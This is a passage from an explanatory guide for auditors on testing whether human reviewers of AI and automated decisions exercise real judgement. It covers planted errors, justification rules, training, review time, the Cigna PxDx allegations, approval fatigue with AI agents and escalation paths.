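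Officers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual. This would normally raise the catch rate, so a low rate is still convincing, but a high one needs more caution. The auditor can check for this effect by comparing review times and override rates during the test with those in the months before it was announced. The bank benefits if officers stay more careful for as long as the programme runs, provided they don't start rejecting correct outputs because they suspect a trap. The auditor can use the 80 correct test cases to check for such rejections.

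The most serious objection to planting errors is that managers will use the results to punish people. Officers who fear this may override anything doubtful or warn each other about suspected test cases. The EDPS calls for failures to trigger a review of the system, not a search for scapegoats. Four planted errors are also too few to tell a careless officer from an unlucky one, so the auditor should agree in writing before the test that the report will give results only for teams. If one officer accepts every planted error within seconds, the auditor still has a duty to the real applicants whose cases that officer handled, and should arrange a blind re-review of a sample of those cases before anyone draws a conclusion about the officer.

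## Required justifications

A reviewer who spots a wrong output still has to change it, and the software often makes changing it harder than accepting it. In the £8,000 loan case, the officer could have confirmed the refusal with one click, but had to type an explanation and get a team leader's signature to approve the loan. Many override processes require a written reason for disagreeing with the AI but not for agreeing with it. Regulators' guidance can encourage this difference. The ICO's audit toolkit, for example, expects organisations to log overrides with reasons. An auditor has to find out whether requiring reasons makes reviewers override more carefully or just less often.

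### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's internal documents, including training materials, after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

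In its reply, reported in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also describes IPIC as a set of business rules, not a trained model, and says the tool does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. But Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens living in the UK.

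The ICO accepted the Home Office's account of the tool when deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. It was not deciding whether officials' reviews were meaningful, so its acceptance is weak evidence that they were.

Having no target for rejections doesn't remove the extra work of writing one up. The Home Office's point about the casework system matters more, because accepting also takes effort, possibly more than typing a reason. An auditor should therefore time each choice until the action takes effect or the case moves on, not just until the click. The auditor should also check whether the person who enters an accepted action considers it afresh or just copies it across.

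Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted to the ICO in August 2025, covers IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in electronic monitoring. It alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may be solely automated. A lawyer for people affected, quoted by Privacy International, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. The missing reasons would be expected if the form asks for none, and they don't show whether the officials considered the cases. An auditor with access to the system could investigate this by timing how long officials take to accept and to reject recommendations, and by arranging a blind re-review of accepted ones.

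### What a written reason adds and what it costs

Requiring reviewers to write down a reason for an override makes them look for one. A loan officer with a vague feeling that an applicant is reliable may struggle to put it into words, and go back to the bank statements. The requirement also makes it harder to do favours for friends. If the officer has named the document that matters, a team leader can check the changed decision more quickly, and so can a colleague who handles a complaint a year later.

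Reasons can also help developers correct the AI. If the reasons for 30 overrides in a quarter include a scanned contract that the system could not read, developers know what to fix. Agreements are less useful to developers and far more numerous. The bank logged 472 overrides among 11,800 cases last quarter, few enough for someone to read every reason. To check whether anyone does, an auditor can pick a problem that recurs in the reasons and ask for the resulting fault report.

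A required justification adds work only when an officer overrides the AI. If an officer has an average of three and a half minutes per case and a reason takes two minutes to write, each override uses more than half the time available for another case. A written reason also gives a manager something to criticise, whereas an officer who wrongly agrees with the AI has written nothing. In Poland's employment service, a trainer who had helped to design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct its results because the ministry would check. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the trainer added that employees would "have to explain themselves", which staff could reasonably take as a threat.

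Some good judgements are hard to put in writing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a recruiter who concludes from an interview that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this because an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9, which looks more precise than an impression. This is less of a problem in lending, where most of the relevant facts are in documents. Employers can't simply exempt impressions from written justification, since prejudice is also hard to put in writing. They can ask for the observation behind the impression, for example that the candidate could not describe a time she had led a team.

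Psychological research gives another reason to worry about a one-sided requirement. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their views to someone else. This expectation encouraged careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. Those who knew tended to shift their views towards it. A reviewer who must give a reason only for an override can easily guess which answer the organisation prefers.

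### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The best experimental evidence on required justifications comes from medicine. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. At some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that antibiotics do not help had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing at these practices fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent of visits. It also fell at the control practices, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, so the requirement accounts for only about 7 of the 18 percentage points.

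A smaller pilot trial had tested the same idea. *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of research on healthcare workers, describes the pilot's prompt. The prompt summarised the treatment guidelines, asked for a reason for prescribing antibiotics, and told the clinician that colleagues would be able to see the reason. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

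*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* by Persell and colleagues (2016) reports the pilot, in which prescribing for diagnoses that did not warrant antibiotics fell from 24.7 per cent in the year before to 5.2 per cent in the year of the trial. But the researchers found no significant link between the fall and the justification prompt or either of the other two measures they tested. All the clinicians had completed an educational module beforehand, and they knew they were in a study. With about 3,000 visits a year, the pilot may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, anyone comparing only the two years' figures would have credited the prompt with cutting prescribing by almost four fifths.

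Later research broadly supports the larger trial. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, found that measures involving accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. But the effect of a prompt may not last. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed up the larger trial a year after the interventions ended and found that inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent in the justification group, while it had fallen from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent in the control group.

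These trials resemble AI review in that professionals made real decisions and only one choice required a reason. But the researchers required a reason for a choice they had good grounds to think wrong. They selected diagnoses for which guidelines advise against antibiotics, and the pilot suppressed the prompt for patients whose chronic conditions might justify an exception. An override form requires a reason for every departure from the AI, including those that correct its errors. The larger trial shows that requiring a reason for a choice can make people choose it less often, so requiring one for overrides may discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

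### Drug alerts, bail decisions and simulated flights

Requiring a reason does not always deter people from overriding, and they do not always give one. Hospital software often warns a doctor that two drugs may interact and asks for a reason if the doctor prescribes them anyway. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined 291,890 such overrides at US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but the researchers classed 53 per cent of the responses as "no reason provided" and rated only 20 per cent as clinically useful to someone checking the order.

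Doctors get used to dismissing alerts because many don't matter for the patient in front of them. A loan officer who overrides the AI three times a week has more time to write and less reason to be irritated, and will probably write better justifications. Still, the study gives auditors grounds to doubt that a completed justification field reflects a real reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used data on more than one million criminal cases in Kentucky to study a case closer to AI review. A 2011 state law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without money bail, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Judges' bail decisions changed markedly at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the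 changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

Kentucky's judges were professionals making consequential decisions with a score in front of them, although the score came from a simple points system. The law introduced the mandatory score, the default and the requirement to give a reason together, so Stevenson's results cannot isolate the effect of that requirement. They do show that requiring a reason need not stop people from overriding. A similar rule seems to have restrained Polish counsellors more, perhaps because they expected the ministry to check their work, whereas judges are hard to discipline for an unpopular decision.

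Whom the default favours also matters in both places. Kentucky's rule made judges explain why they were treating a low-risk defendant more harshly than the default. A bank whose officers must explain why they are lending to someone the AI would refuse is instead making them justify treating the applicant more favourably than the default.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability by having students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than the others. They had to answer for mistakes whether or not they had followed the aid, unlike people who have to explain only their disagreements with it.

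The task was simpler than judging a loan application because other instruments clearly showed when the aid was wrong. Professionals may also respond differently. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), telling pilots they were accountable made no difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more. None of these experiments compared one-sided with two-sided reasons among people reviewing AI decisions, so an organisation that wants to know which works better will have to try both.

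### Alternatives to a one-sided rule

One remedy is to require reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject an output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests training reviewers to justify both choices, which differs somewhat from requiring a written reason every time. If each reason took a minute to write, the bank's 11,328 agreements would require about 190 hours a quarter, and officers would probably soon paste in the same sentence. The bank could instead require reasons for only those agreements that harm the applicant. If one recommendation in five is a refusal, that would take about 40 hours.

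Another option is to require reasons for a random sample of agreements. The software would select about 5 per cent, and ask only after the officer has clicked "agree", so that officers can't tell beforehand which cases will need an explanation. This would produce about 570 reasons a quarter and take under ten hours. Officers must be able to change their decision when asked for a reason, and the log should record any change. If they switched to an override in 45 of the 570 cases, and the sample was representative, they would have switched in about 900 cases if asked about all the quarter's agreements. The auditor should have a panel check some of the switches, because the new decision can also be wrong. Sampling reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it, because every override still needs a reason.

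In the third approach, officers always record a provisional decision before they see the AI's output, as a routine step rather than only as an audit test. They don't have to justify disagreeing with the AI at that stage, because they haven't seen its answer. If the two answers differ, the software can prompt for a reason whichever one the officer chooses. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests having reviewers decide first in several cases, as a test of whether they have enough room for their own judgement.

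Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first makes reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It also takes longer, because the officer must read every file in full. A bank may find the extra time worthwhile for refusals of large loans, and use sampling for everything else.

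### Comparing the effort of each choice

An auditor can measure how much more work it takes to override the AI than to agree with it by processing ten closed cases twice in a test copy of the software, once agreeing and once overriding, and recording the clicks, screens, required text and time until the decision takes effect. The auditor should leave out the time spent reading the file, because a careful officer reads it either way. Agreeing might take two clicks and three seconds, while overriding might take nine clicks, 200 characters of text, nearly three minutes and a one-day wait for a signature.

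The auditor should then watch a few officers, who may work faster than the auditor or paste ready-made reasons from a document. Overriding the AI can justifiably take more effort than accepting its decision, and no particular ratio between the two makes the process a sham. But if management cannot explain why the form requires 200 characters, the auditor can recommend removing the minimum, because officers can meet it without giving a good reason.

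### Telling an empty reason from an adequate one

Here are two reasons that the officer might have written for approving the £8,000 loan:

> Full review of all available information completed. Customer meets lending criteria. AI decision not appropriate in this instance.

> The AI refused the application because of irregular income. Statements show that the irregular payments were for freelance work and stopped five months ago. The applicant has received a salary of £2,150 every month since. A scanned employment contract on file confirms the job, but the system did not read it. Five months is a short record, but the repayments are affordable on the salary alone.

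Someone could paste the first justification into any file, because it states that a review took place but gives no facts about the applicant. The second gives the AI's stated reason, what is wrong with it, the names of the documents, and the main weakness in the case for approval, so a team leader who disagreed would know what to dispute.

Length and fluency are poor guides to a justification's quality, especially now that an officer can ask a chatbot for a convincing paragraph. "Contract on file, salaried since June" would be nearly as useful as the longer version and much better than the polished first one. So the auditor should test what a reason refers to, starting with the easiest checks.

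Auditors can first use a computer to sort all 472 reasons. Suppose 118 consist only of the menu option "other", and another 94 use the same sentence, "Satisfied on review of file". Then 45 per cent of the overrides have no usable explanation. Identical wording isn't always a bad sign, though. If 40 officers wrote "payslip misread" in the same week, they may have sensibly copied a phrase that described a real system fault. A high share of "other" may also mean that the menu lacks the reasons officers need.

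Next, the auditor draws 60 of the remaining 260 reasons and looks for each cited fact in the file as it stood at the time of the decision. In 45 cases the fact is there, in 9 the officer cited none, and in 6 the auditor cannot find it. The auditor should ask about those six before assuming the officer made the fact up, since the officer may have learned it in a phone call. If the sample is typical, about 195 of the 472 overrides, or 41 per cent, rest on a fact that someone else can verify.

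The facts in a reason may be true and still not support the decision. To test this, auditors can remove any words that reveal the decision, then give the reason and the documents it cites to a lender who does not know the outcome. The lender says which decision follows. If the lender would refuse a loan that the officer approved, either the reason is incomplete or the decision is doubtful, and a panel can read the whole file to find out which.

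The auditor can also test whether reasons are specific by removing names, case numbers and sums from them, then asking a reader to match each reason to one of five similar files. With 30 reasons, a reader who guessed would get 6 right on average, so one who gets 8 right has learned almost nothing from the reasons. The longer explanation above should be easy to match.

All these tests can mislead because they measure the quality of the writing. An officer may explain a good decision badly or a bad one well, or may give a plausible reason for a choice made on other grounds. The auditor should therefore compare the quality of the reasons with the results of blind re-review. If overrides with empty reasons are right as often as the others, the bank has a record-keeping problem and should be slow to blame its officers' judgement.

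### What happened when the requirement began

The log may show when the bank started to require reasons, and whether the override rate changed. Suppose it fell from 3.95 to 2.4 per cent. Managers may say that officers stopped making careless changes, while officers may say that they stopped bothering. Both explanations fit the figures. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 500 wrong outputs, the two possibilities might look like this:

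| | Before | After, if officers became more careful | After, if officers became more reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 395 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 300 | 230 | 150 |
| Correct outputs changed | 95 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 295 | 280 | 440 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 76% | 96% | 63% |

The auditor can use the last row to tell them apart. A panel can judge two samples of overridden cases, one from before the change and one from after, without seeing the date, the decision or the written reasons. If the share of correct overrides rose sharply, the requirement probably filtered out bad ones. Even then, officers in the "more careful" column missed 70 more errors than before, and the bank has to decide whether avoiding 85 unnecessary changes was worth that.

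The antibiotic trials show why the auditor also needs a comparison group. The AI may have improved in the same month, or the bank may have retrained its officers. If the bank introduced the requirement in half its branches first, the auditor can compare the two halves. Suppose the override rate fell from 4.0 to 2.4 per cent in the branches with the requirement and from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent in the others. The requirement explains about 1.0 of the 1.6 percentage points, provided the branches would otherwise have changed in the same way. If every branch started on the same day, the auditor can look for a sudden drop in overrides that week and check whether officers began rerunning applications with altered inputs, which would let them change the result without writing a reason.

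## Training, information and time

A simpler override form only helps reviewers who can tell when the AI is wrong. To do that, they need to know where the system fails and have time to look at facts that might contradict it. Organisations tend to offer a training register and a staffing plan as evidence of this. These documents show what training and time the organisation provided, but an auditor has to find out whether reviewers can use them to recognise the AI's errors.

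### Testing what reviewers learned

Suppose the bank's register shows that all 40 loan officers completed a 45-minute online course on the AI system. The officers may have clicked through the slides while doing something else, and the course may have explained how the system works without mentioning any of its past mistakes.

The EDPS checklist calls for scenario exercises based on known failures. In earlier guidance, the regulator says training should include examples of wrong recommendations, instructions for handling at least the most common ones and, depending on the context, a warning about which kind of mistake does more harm. The EDPS also cites research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. Being told only that "the system can make mistakes" doesn't show an officer where to look, but after seeing it miss a scanned contract, the officer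 will check for scans.

To test this, the auditor can reuse the list of past errors drawn up for the planted-error test. If the bank has never compiled such a list itself, its trainers probably had little to teach from, and the auditor can report that straight away. Suppose the list has eight entries. The auditor interviews ten officers separately and asks each when they would distrust the system. If they name one or two failures on average, the auditor checks how many of the eight the training course covers. The course is badly designed if it covers only two, but if it covers all eight, the officers have forgotten them or never took them in.

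The EDPS tells organisations to re-evaluate their oversight procedures after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose a June update enabled the bank's system to read scanned documents, but the new version sometimes confuses pay before and after tax. Officers who took the course in March would still be checking scans and would not know about this error. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the dates of system updates and course revisions.

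Interviews favour people who talk well. An experienced officer may spot errors every day without being able to list them, while a new officer may be able to list them but still miss every example. The auditor should therefore compare the interview answers with the team's scores on planted errors.

### The Austrian employment service ruling

An Austrian court has accepted training as part of the proof that human review was real. The country's public employment service, the AMS, developed an algorithm called AMAS that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. The data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, arguing, among other things, that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their own discretion. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that AMAS did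 not make prohibited automated decisions.

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the AMS trained advisers to assess job seekers independently and to consider factors the algorithm did not capture, such as motivation, housing, debts and details of their qualifications. The algorithm recognised only three levels of education, so it could not distinguish one kind of apprenticeship from another. Advisers interviewed every job seeker before assessing them, and the court found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value. The AMS also monitored advisers' changes so that it could step in if someone routinely accepted the results.

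This training is more useful than a general warning about bias because it tells reviewers which factors the system does not take into account. An auditor could ask advisers to name some of these factors, then read 30 files to see whether the advisers recorded any and whether any recorded factor ever changed an assessment.

The ruling is weaker evidence that such training works. The court found "no indications" that advisers would let the algorithm decide, given the AMS's guidelines and controls, but this finding does not show how often they corrected a wrong result. AMAS had run only as a pilot, from the end of 2018, and had been out of use since January 2021. In auditing terms, the court had much more evidence of the review's design than of its operation.

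Austrian courts also disagreed about the case. The Federal Administrative Court had already ruled for the AMS in December 2020, when, according to the employers' organisation IOE, it stressed that counsellors needed training to assess the outputs critically. A higher court then sided with the authority because it found that the algorithm played a decisive role, and it ordered a new review. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal against the 2025 ruling. But the head of the AMS says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that it will not revive the system, so the training will not be tested under a full caseload.

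### Deciding cases without the AI

A reviewer who cannot decide a case without the AI has little basis for disagreeing with it. This is one reason to test reviewers periodically without the system, as the EDPS recommends. At the bank, the auditor could give ten officers 20 closed files each, with the AI's output removed, and compare their decisions with an expert panel's.

The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors there then did some colonoscopies with the tool and some without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months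 after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something besides fading skill may have lowered the detection figures. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so it cannot establish that AI made the doctors worse. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. Even with the tool, doctors found adenomas in about 25 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The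 finding may also not carry over to work such as reading bank statements, which is quite unlike spotting a polyp on a moving image.

The study is a good reason to test for lost skill, but a poor basis for predicting how much skill a loan officer will lose. Ideally, the bank should run the first unaided test before it introduces the AI, so that it has a baseline for later results. The files also need to be equally difficult each time. For example, the bank could give half the officers set A this year and set B next year, and the other half the reverse.

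Small declines are hard to detect. If the ten officers decide 168 of 200 files correctly in the first year and 152 in the second, their accuracy has dropped from 84 to 76 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that drop runs from almost nothing to about 16 percentage points, so the auditor should test more files before telling the board that officers are losing their skills.

### What the screen shows

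Even a well-trained reviewer cannot correct an error if the screen shows only what the AI already knew. To check this, the auditor sits beside a few reviewers, goes through about 20 cases and notes where each item on the screen comes from. For the £8,000 loan, the notes might look like this:

| Item on the screen | Source | What the officer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse: irregular income" | The AI's output | What the AI concluded |
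| "Average monthly income: £1,900" | A figure the AI used | Whether the figure looks plausible, but not whether it is right |
| Bank statements | The documents behind that figure | That the irregular payments stopped five months ago |
| Scanned employment contract | A document the AI could not read | That the applicant now has a salaried job |

With only the first two items, an officer cannot tell whether the AI's inputs are true or complete.

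The auditor can measure how much missing information limits reviewers by taking 30 errors found on appeal and checking whether the reviewer had access to the evidence against the AI's decision at the time. If that evidence was missing in 18 cases, even perfect reviewers could have caught at most 12 of the errors, or 40 per cent. Adding the missing evidence to the reviewer's screen would raise that limit, but more training would not.

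An AI's explanation of its recommendation is part of its output, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

A document can also be available but take too long to open. If the contract is in a separate system that needs its own login, the auditor should time how long the contract takes to open on a busy morning. Reviewers take more care when watched, so the auditor should also check the system's access records for the previous month.

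### A capacity calculation

An auditor can often find out whether reviewers have enough time before looking at a single case. Suppose a benefits office has 6 reviewers, each with 6 productive hours a day after breaks and meetings, and 1,080 cases arrive daily. The time available for each case is:

**6 reviewers × 360 minutes ÷ 1,080 cases = 2 minutes**

This figure means little until the auditor knows how long a careful review takes. To find out, the auditor times experienced reviewers as they decide 30 typical cases without the AI or a deadline. Suppose they take an average of 7 minutes per case. The auditor should use the average rather than the median because the average reflects the working time spent on the few cases that take half an hour.

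At 7 minutes each, the team could review about 308 cases a day, or 29 per cent of the total, leaving 772 unreviewed. The office would need 21 reviewers to spend 7 minutes on every case.

Managers can reasonably object that AI makes review faster, for example by finding the relevant page. In the study of court cases described earlier, an AI assistant cut review time by more than 25 per cent while accuracy rose. A cut of that size would bring the benefits office's average down to about 5 minutes. Reaching 2 minutes would require a 71 per cent cut, and the office should be able to show that reviewers still catch errors at that speed.

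The office may also argue that most cases are simple. If 700 of the 1,080 need only a minute each, the remaining 380 can have almost 4 minutes each. The auditor should ask how the office decides which cases are simple. If it uses the AI's confidence score, reviewers will spend the least time on the mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

Daily averages can also hide bad days. With two reviewers on holiday, the same caseload leaves 80 seconds per case. The calculation assumes that reviewers do nothing else, which is one reason the EDPS checklist says that operators should have no other tasks during oversight work. The checklist also includes "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, which leave less time for reviewing cases.

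A generous result does not prove careful review, since the log may show that reviewers with 10 minutes per case use only 10 seconds.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second reviews

The most widely reported allegation about review times concerns PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that are not on Cigna's list. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that, according to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

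At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at the faster speed.

Doctors signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took 10 seconds. The average time per claim would leave out any time doctors spent studying the claims elsewhere before signing. But former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and a former executive who helped create the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. One denied claim was for a $350 vitamin D test, which an independent reviewer later found medically necessary.

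Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and that it applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after the patient has received them. On its position page, Cigna adds that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and that these directors have no incentive to deny claims.

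Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for an audit of human review, because a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple rule as easily as a complex model. The 94 per cent figure doesn't settle the dispute, because the allegation concerns the claims Cigna refused. Cigna's strongest point is that comparing two codes takes very little time. But if that is all the doctors did, their medical training added nothing to the software's work. Yet Cigna's letter to the vitamin D patient, signed by a medical director, said the test was not "medically necessary".

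Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes their complaint that Cigna's policies promised decisions by a medical director when the directors were not involved in reviewing the claims. In March 2025, the federal court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The judge dismissed the claims for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But Courthouse News reports that he allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, and some of the claims under California's unfair competition law. He did not accept that a plan's promise is kept as long as a medical director "pushes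 the button".

That ruling decided whether the patients had a case to argue, without deciding whether their allegations are true. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the parties' proposed timetable, the patients would ask by 29 October for permission to represent a wider class, and Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

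### Approving the actions of AI agents

Some staff now review an AI agent's actions before it takes them, which can mean making many small decisions in an hour. For example, an AI customer-service agent might ask an employee for permission to issue a refund or change an address. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use the term "human-in-the-loop checkpoints" for the points where the software waits for permission, clarification or other input before it continues.

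Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Like an override rate, that figure alone does not show whether users read the prompts, because most of the requests may be harmless. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and were watching for problems instead. These users are mostly programmers supervising their own work, so the figures may not apply to an employee who approves refunds for customers.

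Frequent requests reduce people's attention in several ways. Each harmless request makes the next one seem harmless, and a request that interrupts other work gives people a reason to click the quickest answer. Repetition also affects how people see a message. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second time a warning appeared, but dropped less when the warning's look kept changing.

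An auditor can look for this fatigue in the approval log. Suppose an employee handles 300 requests in a shift, spending a median of 14 seconds on each of the first 50 and 2 seconds on each of the last 50, while refusals fall from 9 per cent to 1 per cent. The agent may make riskier requests early in the shift, so the auditor should compare requests of the same type, such as refunds between £50 and £100. If the pattern remains, the employee has probably stopped reading the requests by the end of the shift. The auditor should also check what each request shows, because an employee asked "Allow the agent to update the customer record?" can't judge the change without seeing the old and new entries beside the question.

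Asking people for approval less often may work better than telling them to concentrate harder, which is unlikely to help for long. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic said that confining Claude Code to a restricted area, where it could work freely, had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. A similar cut would leave the employee with 48 requests in a shift, which would take 24 minutes at half a minute each. But no human sees what the agent does inside the restricted area, so the auditor has to test the area's limits, for example by trying to get the agent to issue a £5,000 refund without asking for approval.

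## Escalation paths and whether overrides take effect

A reviewer who spots an error and records a good reason may still not decide the case. In the £8,000 loan example, the officer's approval counted only once a team leader had agreed. An escalation path sends a case to someone else when the reviewer disagrees with the AI or is unsure. These paths are useful because reviewers make mistakes too, but a path can also return every disputed case to the AI's answer. An auditor can check for this by tracing overrides to the resulting letter, payment or other action.

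### How escalation can cancel an override

| Form | What should happen | How the reviewer can lose the power to override |
|---|---|---|
| Second sign-off | A supervisor checks the changed decision before it takes effect | The supervisor refuses almost every change, or leaves it in a queue until the AI's output takes effect |
| Referral to a specialist | Someone with more knowledge decides a difficult case | The specialist sees the AI's answer but not the reviewer's reasons |
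| Tie-break | A rule or a third person settles a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI | The rule favours the AI whenever its confidence is high |
| Authority to halt | A reviewer who suspects a widespread fault can stop the system | Only a senior manager can stop it, and reviewers cannot reach that manager |

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an overseer's capability to act, which includes authority and skill, and the feasibility of acting, which depends on effort, cost and the organisation's policies. A reviewer may have the capability to act even when acting is not feasible. Their template for documenting oversight includes escalation routes and who can halt the system, so an auditor can use it to map the escalation path before testing it. When they applied the template to hiring, they found a risk that neither of two overseers would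 take responsibility. The same can happen with a second sign-off if the officer and the team leader each rely on the other to read the file.

The EDPS recommends a documented tie-break procedure for disagreements between two overseers and between a person and a system with high confidence, with escalation to senior management where necessary. It does not prescribe whose decision should prevail. If a bank's rule lets the AI prevail above 95 per cent confidence, no person has a real say in those cases, and officers can never correct the errors the system makes with the highest confidence.

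In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a human arbitration panel settles disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if Google's AI system replaced the second reader. They used the records of 45,602 women and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases again. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, explain that the pairs saw both the human reader's opinion and the AI's.

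Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI would have recalled 11.8 per cent of the women without cancer for further tests. Arbitration cut this to 3.2 per cent. But the arbitrating pairs also overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had rightly recalled a woman with cancer, including 80 in which the original screening had missed the disease. They had some reason to doubt it, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location. An auditor should therefore check arbitration for wrong decisions in both directions. The number of arbitrations also rose from 3,449 with two human readers to 5,283 with the AI, and an organisation that doesn't plan staffing for such an increase will create a queue.

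### Nurses who need a doctor's approval

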